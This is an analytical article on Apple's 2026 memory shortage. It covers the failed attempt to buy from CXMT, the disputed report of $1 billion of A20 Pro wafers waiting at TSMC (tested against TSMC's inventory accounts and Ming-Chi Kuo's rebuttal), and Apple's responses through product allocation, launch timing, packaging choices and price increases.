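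Cook told analysts in July that the DRAM market has primarily three suppliers, so if all of them were short, Apple had almost no one else to buy from. Tom's Hardware reported that many buyers had signed agreements in the preceding months that guaranteed them supply for several years. Apple, by contrast, had moved from discounted contracts of a year or longer to negotiating every quarter, according to Saleem.

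Apple could plausibly run short of a part despite having $147 billion in cash and securities, because money helps less once manufacturers have promised their output to other buyers. On the July call, Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley asked whether Apple intended to sign multi-year agreements of its own. Cook answered his questions about prices but not that one.

Some evidence points the other way. Wccftech reported supply-chain talk from early April that Apple was buying up "all available mobile DRAM on the market" to keep it from competitors. Daishin Securities, a Korean brokerage, gave a similar account a few days later. If Apple had hoarded memory in the spring, it would be odd for the company to be scrambling for more in August.

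Cook's remarks in July partly explain this. He said Apple still had memory in stock from earlier purchases, but expected to benefit less from it after September. Some of that stock may have been unusable for the new phone, because memory already packaged to sit on top of an A19 Pro wouldn't suit the A20 Pro's side-by-side layout. Apple could therefore have had plenty of memory for its older phones and too little for the new one. Alternatively, the talk in April may have been exaggerated.

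### The attempt to buy from CXMT

The obvious fourth supplier was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) attributed its recent gains partly to the same shift that caused the shortage, in which foreign memory makers were moving capacity toward servers and HBM and leaving more of the consumer market to CXMT.

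Apple tested CXMT's chips and discussed prices with the company. Brecher, relaying Culpan, wrote that the effort failed because the two companies couldn't agree on a price. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026), citing DigiTimes, reported that Apple wanted a lower quote for LPDDR5X and that CXMT refused to go below the Korean manufacturers' prices.

CXMT had two reasons to hold firm. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and one cost analysis found that with its older equipment it needs about 30% more wafers for the same output. It also didn't need the business, because Huawei and Xiaomi had already taken most of its production on long, high-priced contracts.

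DigiTimes presented the approach as a bargaining tactic to frighten Samsung and SK Hynix into cutting their prices. A reader commenting under the MacRumors article thought Apple simply wanted more memory, and Cook's comments support that view. Asked about sourcing on 30 July, he said it was unclear whether more suppliers would lower prices, "but it could help on the supply side". Apple also kept pursuing a supplier that had refused to undercut the others, which it would have had little reason to do if it were worried only about cost.

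Apple kept pursuing CXMT memory after the reports of failed price talks. On 9 August, Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was testing the memory in iPhones and MacBooks and wanted White House approval to use it in devices sold in China.

Apple didn't legally need permission to buy CXMT's memory chips. The Pentagon had put CXMT on its 1260H list of companies it links to the Chinese military, but this doesn't block trade between private firms (TNW, 2026). However, the Commerce Department might later add CXMT to its Entity List, whose licensing requirements could cut off the supply, so Apple was lobbying for an assurance before it came to depend on the company.

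Export licensing would have been a more serious obstacle for the A20 Pro. A Bloomberg article reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) said that sending controlled technical information to advanced Chinese chip factories requires a license, which the government would refuse in most cases. Apple could still buy standard parts, and its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said there "isn't a lot of customization" in memory, according to iClarified's *Commerce Secretary Opposes Apple's Chinese Memory Chip Plan* (2026). That may be true of a memory package soldered onto a circuit board, but the supplier of a part that has to fit beside the processor inside TSMC's package would probably need to know its dimensions and where its contacts go.

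CXMT was therefore unlikely to supply memory for any A20 Pros waiting in August, but it could have helped indirectly. Evans (2026) pointed out in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that using Chinese memory in devices sold in China would free other suppliers' memory for the rest of the world.

Officials in Washington mostly opposed the plan. The senators, from both parties, asked Apple to promise by 21 August that it would use no memory from CXMT or from YMTC, another Chinese manufacturer. They noted that from December 2027 federal agencies may not buy products containing either company's chips, and they doubted that Apple would confine the memory to China for long. Micron also urged the White House to block the plan, iClarified reported. In mid-August the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration was "not in favor of that".

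On 24 August Evans passed on a Wccftech report that the administration would allow the purchases after President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Evans warned that the report relied heavily on one social media post. A week later CXMT sued the Pentagon over its listing, according to AppleInsider's *Potential Apple RAM supplier CXMT sues feds* (2026). In September, TechSpot's *Apple is reportedly exploring a Chinese memory supplier, and it's politically loaded* (2026) still described Apple as exploring the idea. No approval or supply agreement had become public by early December.

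### What Apple said on 30 July

The transcript of Apple's earnings call, held six days before Culpan's story, does not fully confirm that memory was holding up the new iPhone, though people have read it that way.

Parekh said Apple expected the effect of supply constraints on iPhones, Macs and iPads to "increase significantly" from the June quarter to the September quarter. Apple forecast that revenue growth would slow from 16% to between 9% and 11%. Exchange rates accounted for about 2.5 percentage points of the slowdown. At the middle of the forecast, that leaves about 3.5 points for supply, in addition to whatever growth Apple had already lost to shortages in the June quarter.

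Cook then said that "advanced nodes", meaning TSMC's newest manufacturing processes, were "the primary supply constraint now". He said the cause was "a demand forecast issue, to be candid", because iPhones and Macs had sold far better than Apple expected and its suppliers had little room to make more. Fortune (2026) likewise wrote of his remarks that the crunch made it harder for Apple to obtain advanced processors.

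When Cook discussed memory, he talked mostly about its cost. His comment that more suppliers would help with supply implies that Apple wanted more memory, and in June he had complained openly of "less supply". But he didn't say on this call that a lack of DRAM was stopping Apple from building phones. He called processors the *primary* constraint, which doesn't rule out memory as a smaller one.

### Too few processors and too many

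Six days after Cook said Apple couldn't get enough processors, Culpan reported that Apple processors were piling up at TSMC. The two statements almost certainly concern different chips, in which case both can be true.

Cook was explaining why products already on sale had run short. The A20 Pro wasn't in any product yet, so it couldn't have sold better than Apple expected. The iPhones on sale were mainly the iPhone 17 family, with the A19 and A19 Pro. MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) had reported in April that those two chips were the bottleneck because TSMC makes them on the same 3-nanometer process as AI chips.

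That process, N3, was in unusually high demand in 2026. Apple uses versions of it for the A17 to A19 iPhone processors and the M3 to M5 Mac chips, according to Chiam and colleagues, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their AI chips to it that year. They estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The A20 Pro uses N2, so a stock of its wafers does not shorten the wait for an iPhone 17 or a MacBook.

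| Apple chip | TSMC process | Used in | Reported shortage in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A19, A19 Pro | N3 | iPhone 17 family | processors |
| M-series (M3 to M5) | N3 | Macs and some iPads | processors |
| A20 Pro | N2 | iPhone 18 Pro | memory, according to Culpan |

DRAM prices affected every row, since all these products need memory.

Cook didn't name a process on the July call, and "advanced nodes" could include N2. Most of the September quarter came before the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale, but Apple was building stock for the launch then and may have wanted more A20 Pros than TSMC could make. Even so, at any one time, either processors or memory limits how many phones Apple can build with a given chip. If A20 Pro wafers were waiting for DRAM in early August, more wafers would not have let Apple build more phones.

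## Whether $1 billion of processors was waiting at TSMC

The public evidence for the stockpile is one figure in TSMC's results for the second quarter of 2026. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, days of inventory rose by 7 days to 87, "primarily due to the ramp of N2 technology". The A20 Pro is an N2 chip, and Culpan's report cited the rise as support for the $1 billion figure.

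### Seven extra days

A company's inventory days are the value of its inventory divided by its average daily cost of goods sold. A company with $300 million of inventory and a cost of goods sold of $100 million a day has three days of inventory.

TSMC's revenue for the quarter was $40.2 billion and its gross margin was 67.7%, so its cost of goods sold was the remaining 32.3%, or about $13 billion. That is $0.14 billion a day over the quarter's 91 days. Seven days of that cost is $1.0 billion, the same as the reported value of the waiting processors.

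Culpan may have done this calculation, but his public text doesn't show how he reached the number. The match could also be a coincidence, since a source might give a round figure like "around $1 billion", and anything from about $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion would have seemed to match it.

If the number came from TSMC's results, it relies on the assumption that Apple's wafers made up the whole increase and were waiting for memory. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, attributed the increase mainly to N2, which several companies use. In their prepared remarks, neither he nor C.C. Wei, the chief executive, mentioned wafers held up by a lack of DRAM, though Wei did say that rising component prices were hurting consumer products.

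### How TSMC counts the days

The sum above is also less exact than it looks. TSMC's quarterly management reports give inventory days without a formula, but its annual reports include one for the yearly figure. TSMC divides 365 by inventory turnover, which is the cost of sales divided by average inventory.

For the second quarter of 2026, this method gives 77 days, using the average of the opening and closing stock. MacroMicro (2026), an economic research service, published 76.5 days, up from 70.5, which is what the method gives if every quarter is counted as 90 days. TSMC's own figure of 87 days is about ten days higher.

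Using only the closing stock gives 86 days for June, close to the reported figure, but 73 days for March, when TSMC (2026) reported 80. The averaging method gives results 11–12% too low in both quarters, so TSMC probably does average its stock but divides it by a narrower set of costs. If so, a day of inventory was worth about $0.125 billion and the seven extra days come to $0.88 billion, which is also consistent with "around $1 billion".

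### What the balance sheet shows

The balance sheet shows a much larger increase. The table uses TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) and *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Both columns use an exchange rate of NT$31.918 to the dollar, the rate TSMC (2026) used for 30 June.

| Kind of stock | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Change |
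|---|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | $6.67 billion | $8.89 billion | +$2.22 billion |
| Finished goods | $1.00 billion | $1.11 billion | +$0.11 billion |
| Raw materials | $1.32 billion | $1.25 billion | −$0.06 billion |
| Supplies and spare parts | $0.77 billion | $0.82 billion | +$0.05 billion |
| Total | $9.76 billion | $12.08 billion | +$2.32 billion |

TSMC's inventory grew by $2.3 billion, more than twice what the seven days would account for. Part of the gap comes from business growth. Daily costs rose by about 6%, so TSMC could have added almost $0.6 billion of stock without changing its inventory days. Much of the rest is probably because inventory days are calculated from an average balance, in which the June balance has only half the weight.

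Nearly all the growth was in "work in process", TSMC's term for goods that a factory has started but not finished. Processor wafers waiting for memory would belong there. If the processors were finished, as Cult of Mac described them, they would belong under finished goods, which rose by only $0.11 billion.

The rise was also unusual for the season. In the second quarter of 2025, when TSMC was making processors for the iPhone 17, work in progress grew by less than $0.4 billion. The increase a year later was six times as large. The yearly build-up for a new iPhone can't explain that difference, and the main change between the two quarters was N2.

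The increase could include $1 billion of A20 Pro wafers, but it could also include many other things. Sales of chips for high-performance computing, TSMC's category for AI and data-center processors, rose by 20% in the quarter to 66% of revenue, and wafers for those customers are counted in the same line of the accounts. MacroMicro interpreted the build-up as preparation for N2 production in the second half of the year, and advised investors to watch shipments of Nvidia's next AI system. It did not mention Apple in this context.

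### How much stock a new process creates by itself

A wafer counts as work in progress from the day TSMC starts it, even if nothing is delaying it. N2 production was growing quickly, so its lines were filling with partly made wafers. Their value can be roughly estimated.

The calculation starts with the cost of making an N2 wafer. On the July call, Huang said he expected N2 to lower TSMC's gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the third quarter. N2 provided 8% of wafer revenue that quarter. To lower the average by 3.5 points, the midpoint of his range, N2's own margin must have been about 44 points below the rest of the company's (3.5 divided by 0.08). The rest had a gross margin of about 70%, so N2's was roughly 26%. On these figures, making an N2 wafer cost TSMC about three-quarters of its price.

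TSMC earned about $1.2 billion from N2 in the second quarter and $3.7 billion in the third. Both figures are slight overestimates because they apply N2's share of wafer revenue to total revenue, which also includes packaging and other services. Based on these figures, the wafers cost about $0.9 billion to make in the second quarter and $2.8 billion in the third.

If a wafer takes 100 days to make and its cost builds up evenly, the wafers on the line are on average half finished and together account for about 50 days' worth of production costs. That gives around $0.5 billion of N2 work in progress at the end of March and $1.5 billion at the end of June. The difference is again $1 billion, the reported figure, even though this calculation assumes that no wafers are waiting.

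The estimate could easily be wrong by a third or more. The stock would be smaller if TSMC counts some of the cost of half-empty new factories as an expense for the quarter instead of adding it to the value of the wafers, as it may do. But wafers for the fourth quarter were already entering the line by June, which would make the stock larger. Even so, normal growth in N2 probably accounts for a large part of the $2.2 billion.

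The accounts are further limited by their date, 30 June, which was 36 days before Culpan published. Most A20 Pro wafers finished in late July or early August would have been in production at the end of June, and would have counted as work in progress however much memory Apple had. A queue for memory could also have formed entirely in July, too late to appear in these accounts.

TSMC also had no reason to write down waiting processors, because an A20 Pro wafer keeps its value as long as Apple still needs it. So although TSMC reversed about $33 million of earlier write-downs across all its inventory in the second quarter, this isn't evidence against the stockpile.

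### Kuo's reply

Ming-Chi Kuo of TF International Securities responded to the report in a long post on X on 10 August. Stock News' *Ming-Chi Kuo Dismisses Claims of Apple Chip Stockpile* (2026) gives the fullest account of the post.

Kuo disputed only the reported stockpile. He accepted that memory was short and wrote that Apple had cut its 2026 hardware shipment plans because of the shortage.

He gave three reasons for not using TSMC's inventory days as evidence:

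- Inventory days usually rise when TSMC begins large-scale production on a new process.
- TSMC's inventory includes finished goods, raw materials, supplies and spare parts as well as work in progress.
- Apple was not the only company using N2 in 2026. Kuo named AMD and MediaTek, and tbreak's summary adds Qualcomm.

In a passage that iPhone in Canada's *Ming-Chi Kuo Refutes Claims of Massive Apple Chip Bottleneck* (2026) quotes, Kuo also wrote that Apple plans its processor production at least three months ahead, "based on the amount of memory expected to be available". He accepted that TSMC sometimes builds up work in progress early, but saw no benefit in doing so when another part is the bottleneck, because Apple would only be paying for processors it couldn't finish. He thought Apple and TSMC, with their strong records in managing supply chains, were unlikely to let processors pile up like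 this.

On 11 August, the day after Kuo's post, TSMC's board approved accounts that greatly weakened the point about other kinds of stock. The breakdown in the table above comes from those accounts. Work in progress made up 96% of the increase, and raw materials had fallen. Neither Kuo nor Culpan could have known this from TSMC's published July results, which gave only the total.

The point about other customers is much harder to get around, because TSMC doesn't break down its N2 inventory by customer.

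### Do inventory days rise with every new process?

TSMC's annual figures broadly support Kuo. TSMC began volume production of 5-nanometer chips in 2020 and of 3-nanometer chips at the end of 2022. According to its report for 2022, its inventory averaged 58.9 days in 2019, 64.0 in 2020, 78.5 in 2021 and 82.6 in 2022. The report for 2023 lists inventory turnover of 4.18 times, which works out to about 87 days.

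Inventory days therefore rose by about five in the first year of each process. But they rose by more than 14 in 2021, when TSMC wasn't introducing a new generation, and by another four in 2022. A worldwide chip shortage distorted the figures for those years, and growing 5-nanometer production probably added to the rise. Yearly averages are too coarse to separate these causes. They show that a rise like the one in 2026 is normal for TSMC, but they don't show that a new process is always the reason.

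The previous quarter provides better evidence. Inventory days had already risen from 74 to 80 between January and March 2026. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the April call, attributes this to the N2 ramp and strong demand for N3. Finished A20 Pro wafers were very unlikely to be piling up for lack of memory in March, half a year before the phone went on sale. N2 had apparently raised inventory by almost as many days without a DRAM shortage contributing.

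All of this weakens the inventory figure as evidence for a stockpile, but it isn't evidence against one. If someone at TSMC told Culpan that $1 billion of Apple wafers was on the shelves, that claim doesn't depend on how many spare parts TSMC owned or how its inventory changed in 2020.

### Could Apple's planning have failed?

Kuo's claim about Apple's planning is relevant to whether the stockpile existed. He based it on "my industry checks", meaning contacts he didn't name, so the direct evidence on both sides comes from anonymous sources. Kuo's contacts had the easier question to answer, since many people at Apple's suppliers would know roughly how far ahead it orders and far fewer would know what was in TSMC's storage. But how Apple usually orders is only weak evidence of what happened that summer, when conditions were unusual.

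In Kuo's account, Apple matched its processors to the memory it expected, which could differ from the memory it actually received. An advanced wafer goes through well over a thousand steps and takes about three to four months to make. Wafers that TSMC finished in the first days of August would have started in April or early May, when Apple was still guessing how much memory it would have in August.

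If a supplier then delivered late or delivered less than promised, Apple couldn't undo those starts. TSMC could start fewer new wafers, but the ones already in production would keep coming out for about another three months. It could also stop some wafers partway, but they would still be work in progress.

Kuo said that Apple cut its shipment plans, but he didn't say when. If Apple made the cut early in the year, it would have ordered fewer wafers from the start, and Kuo is probably right that no processors piled up. If it made the cut in June or July, TSMC was already making processors for the larger plan, and some of them would have been left without memory for a while.

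Apple might also have been willing to hold spare processors. At an interest rate of 5%, holding $1 billion of wafers for a month costs about $4 million, far less than Apple would lose by launching a phone with too few processors. TSMC may have been bearing that cost anyway, since goods in its inventory are normally goods it hasn't yet sold. Giving up production slots could have been far more expensive. Culpan had reported earlier in the year that TSMC had almost sold out two years of N2 capacity, so a customer that canceled wafers in May might not have been able to get them back in September. A stock of processors also lets Apple use memory as soon as it arrives.

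The argument from both companies' reputations is weak. Eleven days before Kuo's post, Cook had blamed Apple's shortage of advanced processors on its own demand forecast. Apple could have made the opposite mistake with another set of products and ordered too many processors.

Still, $1 billion of processors would pile up only after a large mistake. Apple buys DRAM from three companies and would normally hear of a problem weeks before a delivery was due. Kuo's argument makes a stockpile less likely, especially one that grew for months, but it is much weaker against a backlog of a few weeks that formed in July.

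### How many processors $1 billion would be

The size of the supposed mistake depends on how many chips $1 billion represents. Four assumptions are needed to estimate it.

**Dies per wafer.** From the reported size of the A20 Pro die, about 650 complete dies fit on a wafer.

**Yield** is the share of dies that work. TSMC doesn't disclose it for N2, though Wei called it good in October, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). A range of 70% to 90% seems reasonable for a small die in a new process, which gives 455 to 585 good dies per wafer.

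TSMC doesn't publish its price for an N2 wafer either. The estimate here uses $30,000, a figure that circulated widely in the press before N2 production began. TSMC's average revenue per wafer across all its processes was about $8,500 in the fourth quarter of 2025.

Whether the chips are valued at cost or at selling price makes the biggest difference. Accounts normally value stock at what it cost to make, which can be far below its selling price. According to TSMC's inventory statement for the end of 2020, when its 5-nanometer process was new, finished goods that had cost NT$21.3 billion had a net realizable value (what the company expects to get for them, less any remaining costs) of NT$50.1 billion. Cost was therefore 43% of value for finished goods, and only 25% for work in progress.

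An A20 Pro wafer that is ready for packaging is closer to finished goods than a typical half-made wafer is, so the table uses 43% as the low estimate of cost. The high estimate is three-quarters of the price, as calculated above from N2's effect on TSMC's margin. The first row assumes that packaging and testing, without the memory, add $20 to the price of each processor.

| What $1 billion measures | Number of wafers | Chips at 70% yield | Chips at 90% yield |
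|---|---|---|---|
| Price of packaged processors | about 25,000 | 12 million | 14 million |
| Price of wafers, at $30,000 each | 33,000 | 15 million | 20 million |
| TSMC's cost, at 75% of the price | 44,000 | 20 million | 26 million |
| TSMC's cost, at 43% of the price | 78,000 | 35 million | 45 million |

A wafer price of $25,000 would raise the numbers in the last three rows by a fifth, and $35,000 would lower them by a seventh.

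Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, but market researchers estimate that it shipped around 75–80 million iPhones of all models in each recent launch quarter (October to December). A stock of 12 to 20 million processors would be enough for between a sixth and a quarter of those phones. A stock of 45 million would be enough for more than half, although only the most expensive new iPhones use the A20 Pro.

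The bottom row is also hard to believe because 78,000 wafers at $30,000 each would sell for $2.3 billion, more than 60% of TSMC's third-quarter N2 revenue from all customers. TSMC can't have had that many finished Apple wafers idle in early August unless its N2 sales that quarter were mostly old stock. $1 billion of wafers at that price would be about 27% of the quarter's N2 revenue, which is a lot but not absurd.

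Culpan's figure is hard to explain as an estimate from inventory days, because TSMC's accounts value stock at cost, and $1 billion at cost implies at least 20 million chips and perhaps twice as many. The smaller, more plausible numbers of chips require $1 billion at selling prices, which would have to come from a source or a different calculation. If Culpan did use the accounts, he probably attributed too much of TSMC's stock to Apple.

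The smaller numbers also give an idea of how badly Apple's planning would have had to fail. TechSpot reported a plan for about 200 million phones over the life of the generation. Spread over a year, that is just under 4 million a week, although some of those phones were to use the plain A20. At 4 million processors a week, if memory deliveries stopped completely, 16 million processors would be waiting after four weeks, worth about $0.9 billion at the wafer price with a yield of 80%. If half the expected memory arrived, the same number would take eight weeks to accumulate.

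Four weeks is much less than the three to four months it takes to make a wafer, so TSMC couldn't have prevented the pile by starting fewer wafers when the trouble began. However, a complete stop is an extreme case. If deliveries had instead been halved for eight weeks, the trouble would have begun in early June, and Apple would have had two months to find more memory before Culpan's story appeared.

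At the mid-2026 estimate of $145 for 12 GB of DRAM, the missing memory for 16 million phones would have cost about $2.3 billion, more than twice the reported $1 billion value of the processors.

Some queue is also normal, because TSMC needs a supply of wafers in front of the packaging line to keep it running. A week's supply would be 4 million processors, or more than $0.2 billion at the wafer price. Someone who saw the shelves in early August could have been looking at a mix of ordinary stock and backlog, so Culpan and Kuo may disagree more about the cause than about what was physically there.

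### What happened to inventory in the third quarter

TSMC reported its third-quarter results on 15 October. 张雅琦's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the earnings call, reports 82 days of inventory, five fewer than in June. TSMC attributed the fall mainly to higher wafer shipments.

| Quarter | Inventory days | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 76 | – |
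| Third quarter of 2025 | 74 | strong shipments of N3 and 5-nanometer wafers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 74 | no change |
| First quarter of 2026 | 80 | N2 ramp and strong N3 demand |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 87 | N2 ramp |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 82 | higher wafer shipments |

The third-quarter change could be consistent with the waiting processors leaving TSMC once the memory arrived. TSMC's costs in the quarter were about $15.7 billion, or $0.17 billion a day, so five days come to $0.85 billion, close to the reported $1 billion. But this calculation, like the one for June, assigns a change in the whole company's ratio to a single customer.

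TSMC's inventory was almost certainly larger than in June, although the company was selling it faster. Inventory days fell by only 6% between the two quarters while daily costs rose by about 20%, so the inventory itself grew by about 13%.

One would expect inventory days to fall even without a stockpile, because the wafers that filled the N2 lines in the spring became products in the summer and autumn. TSMC (2025) also reported a smaller fall in the third quarter of 2025. A rise wouldn't have shown that Apple's processors were still waiting, because other N2 customers were increasing their orders and TSMC expected to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027.

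N2's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, so its sales in dollars roughly tripled. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in TSMC's gross margin to larger shipments of 2-nanometer chips. Some of those chips were certainly A20 Pros, since the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale in September. A lack of memory therefore didn't stop all A20 Pro shipments for the whole summer, and Culpan never suggested that it had. The shipments don't show whether some of the processors had waited at TSMC through July.

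TSMC's smartphone revenue is a little more informative. It grew by 10% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 19% in the same period of 2025. Processors stuck at TSMC at the end of September would have slowed growth, because TSMC would not yet have sold them. But the smaller orders that Kuo described would also have slowed it, as would Apple's decision to leave the cheaper iPhone 18 out of the September launch. Other phone makers were also struggling with memory prices and buying fewer processors.

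## What Apple could do with too little memory

A phone maker that runs short of one part can reserve it for the most profitable products, postpone some models, redesign others to need less of it, raise prices, or build up stock while it still can. Apple did or reportedly did all of these in 2026, though not always because of memory. Most take months to have an effect, and the iPhone 18 Pro was six weeks from going on sale when Culpan published, so few could still help that phone.

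### Favoring the products that earn most

If memory limits how many devices a company can build, it should compare products by revenue per gigabyte of memory. By that measure, Apple's cheapest desktop, the Mac mini, does much worse than the iPhone 18 Pro. Pulse 2.0's *Apple Reports Mac Mini And Mac Studio In Short Supply* lists the base Mac mini with 16 GB, and it has cost $799 since June. The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB and starts at $1,199. With 48 GB, Apple can build four of the phones, which sell for $4,796 in total, or three of the Macs, which sell for $2,397.

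Those figures are revenue, and Apple doesn't publish its profit on each product. But the Mac mini would need twice the iPhone's gross margin to earn as much profit per gigabyte of memory. Apple's hardware overall had a gross margin of about 37.5% in the June quarter, excluding tariff refunds. If the iPhone's margin is similar, the Mac mini would need about 75%, which is implausible for a cheap desktop computer.

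The table extends the comparison to other iPhones at their September prices. For the foldable iPhone Duo, it uses the memory size the press expected before launch.

| Product | Starting price | Memory | Revenue per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini | $799 | 16 GB | $50 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,199 | 12 GB | $100 |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,299 | 12 GB | $108 |
| iPhone 17 | $899 | 8 GB | $112 |
| iPhone Duo | $1,999 | 12 GB | $167 |

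The iPhone 17 brings in slightly more money per gigabyte of memory than the iPhone 18 Pro, so Apple had little reason to take memory from the older phone to build the new one. The Mac was the obvious place to take it from.

Several Macs were hard to get in 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Says Mac Studio and Mac Mini Will Be in Short Supply* (2026) quotes Cook as saying on 30 April that those two desktops might take "several months to reach supply demand balance". By August MacTrast had added the MacBook Air to the list and blamed memory for all three shortages. But Cook, as quoted by Pulse 2.0, had said the main constraint was the advanced processes that Apple's processors depend on, "not memory".

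The Mac shortages are therefore poor evidence that Apple moved memory from Macs to iPhones. Apple also had to divide N3 wafers between iPhone and Mac processors, and a shortage of either memory or processors would have made customers wait for their Macs.

By the start of May, Apple had removed the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory from its store, according to *Apple may take "several months" to catch up to Mac mini*. That computer used as much memory as 42 iPhone 18 Pros, which would sell for about $50,000. Apple kept selling other Mac Studios with the same M3 Ultra processor, which suggests that it removed the version with the most memory because it was short of memory rather than processors.

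Whatever Apple did, it didn't leave the Mac line as a whole badly short of memory. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) quotes John Ternus, Cook's successor as chief executive, saying in November that Apple had never sold more Macs in a fiscal year. Apple had good reasons not to push this kind of allocation too far, since someone who can't get a Mac may buy a Windows computer and stay with it, and the Mac was bringing Apple many new customers.

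### Holding back the standard iPhone 18

In September Apple launched only the two Pro phones and the Duo. The standard iPhone 18 will reportedly follow in spring 2027, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Are Coming on September 18*. The plan to leave out this popular model seems to be older than the memory shortage, although it looks like rationing.

MacRumors, citing The Information, reported on 12 August 2025 that the cheaper iPhone 18 models would not arrive until spring 2027. The article gave no reason for splitting the launch. Phone memory probably still cost less than half its mid-2026 price then, so a shortage is unlikely to have been the original motive.

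*Apple Reportedly Delaying Base iPhone 18 To Squeeze More Margin* (Sohail, 2026) later gave the memory explanation, citing a tipster on Weibo who wrote that Apple wanted to protect its margins by keeping the iPhone 17 in production for longer. The iPhone 17 uses an older processor and parts that Apple was already buying. Sohail's site, Wccftech, rated the rumor 55% likely, which it calls "plausible".

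Both accounts could be partly right. Apple may have chosen the spring date for other reasons and then found it convenient during the shortage, or the tipster may have used the shortage to explain a schedule that was already known. No public evidence shows that the shortage changed the date.

Delaying the iPhone 17's successor saves some memory, because the iPhone 17 has 8 GB and the new model will probably have more. Apple also loses few sales by waiting while the iPhone 17 is doing well, and iPhone revenue grew by about 20% in each of the four quarters of that model's cycle.

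But every additional iPhone 17 needs an A19, which was also scarce. The delay also pushes iPhone 18 memory purchases toward 2027. According to Snell, Ternus told analysts in November that Apple expected memory prices to keep rising after the December quarter, so Apple may pay more by waiting.

### Less memory or older packaging

Apple can also build more phones from the same supply by putting less memory in each. Kuo predicted in June 2026 that the standard iPhone 18 and the cheaper iPhone 18e would have 9 GB, made up of six 1.5 GB dies, according to MacRumors' *2027 iPhone 18 and iPhone 18e to Get 9GB RAM* (2026). Cult of Mac noted that earlier reports had predicted 12 GB. The memory for three 12 GB phones is enough for four 9 GB phones.

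Saleem estimated that 12 GB of phone memory would cost Apple $180 in 2027, or $15 per gigabyte. At that price, leaving out 3 GB would also save about $45 on each phone.

If Kuo is right, the new phone will still have 1 GB more than the iPhone 17, but Apple will have given up most of an increase it may have planned. A cut below 8 GB would be much harder to justify, because AI features that run on the phone need memory and the owner can't add any later. Apple didn't cut the memory in the iPhone 18 Pro either, which has 12 GB like the previous model.

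The second reported change is to packaging. At the end of April, a tipster known as Jukan wrote that Apple had dropped WMCM for the standard A20 because DRAM was scarce and expensive, but had kept it for the A20 Pro. TweakTown's *Apple A20 chip to skip TSMC's WMCM tech amid DRAM shortages* and Saleem both relayed the claim. Kuo had earlier expected the A20 to use WMCM, though MacRumors had noted in 2025 that WMCM might be limited to the more expensive models.

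The older packaging doesn't reduce the amount of memory a phone needs. Saleem argued that WMCM was less worth paying for without additional memory, but Apple adopted it for the A20 Pro without adding any. Apple advertised WMCM's better cooling, which is easier to leave out of a cheaper phone.

InFO-PoP has advantages in a shortage, because TSMC needs the memory later and wastes less of it. The memory also comes as a separate package, which may make it easier to switch suppliers. WMCM requires close coordination with memory makers, according to TweakTown. A company worried about late deliveries could reasonably prefer the older method for its less expensive phone.

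Nobody has confirmed the change. Apple's September announcement describes the A20 Pro's packaging but doesn't mention the standard A20, which had not appeared in any product by early December. Confirming the change will require a teardown of an iPhone 18.

### Raising prices

Apple began raising prices on Thursday 25 June. It said that day that it could no longer shield customers from the cost of memory and storage, according to Nellis and Soni in *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket*. The increases covered every Mac and iPad and several home products, but not the iPhone.

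The June figures below come from *Apple Has Raised Prices on 14 Products, Including MacBooks and More* (MacRumors, 2026), and the September figures come from *iPhone 18 Pro Vs. iPhone Duo* (Smith, 2026). The last two rows compare each Pro phone with the model it replaced.

| Product | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June** | | | |
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
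| Mac mini (M4) | $599 | $799 | 33% |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | $1,999 | $2,499 | 25% |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | $3,999 | $5,299 | 33% |
| iPad | $349 | $449 | 29% |
| iPad Pro | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| **September** | | | |
| iPhone 17 | $799 | $899 | 13% |
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,099 | $1,199 | 9% |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,199 | $1,299 | 8% |

Apple raised the Mac mini's price in two steps. It first discontinued the $599 version, which Fortune (2026) reported at the start of May. The cheapest remaining model cost $799. In June, Apple brought back the basic configuration at $799, which was $200 more than the same computer cost in April.

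Apple generally raised prices most on products that had a lot of memory for their price. Before June, a Mac mini sold for $37 per gigabyte of memory and an iPhone 17 Pro for $92, so the same increase in the cost of a gigabyte required a much larger percentage rise on the Mac.

Smith points out that Apple used to take $100 off the previous year's standard iPhone each September. That would have brought the iPhone 17 down to $699. Instead, Apple raised its price by 13%, to $899, and also added $100 to the price of the two-year-old iPhone 16.

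In August, *iPhone 18 Pro price* (Miller, 2026) cited estimates that the Pro phones' price would rise by $100 to $300. Apple chose a $100 increase, which was less than many people had expected, according to *iPhone 18 Pro Price Hike to Be Lower Than Expected* (Charlton, 2026).

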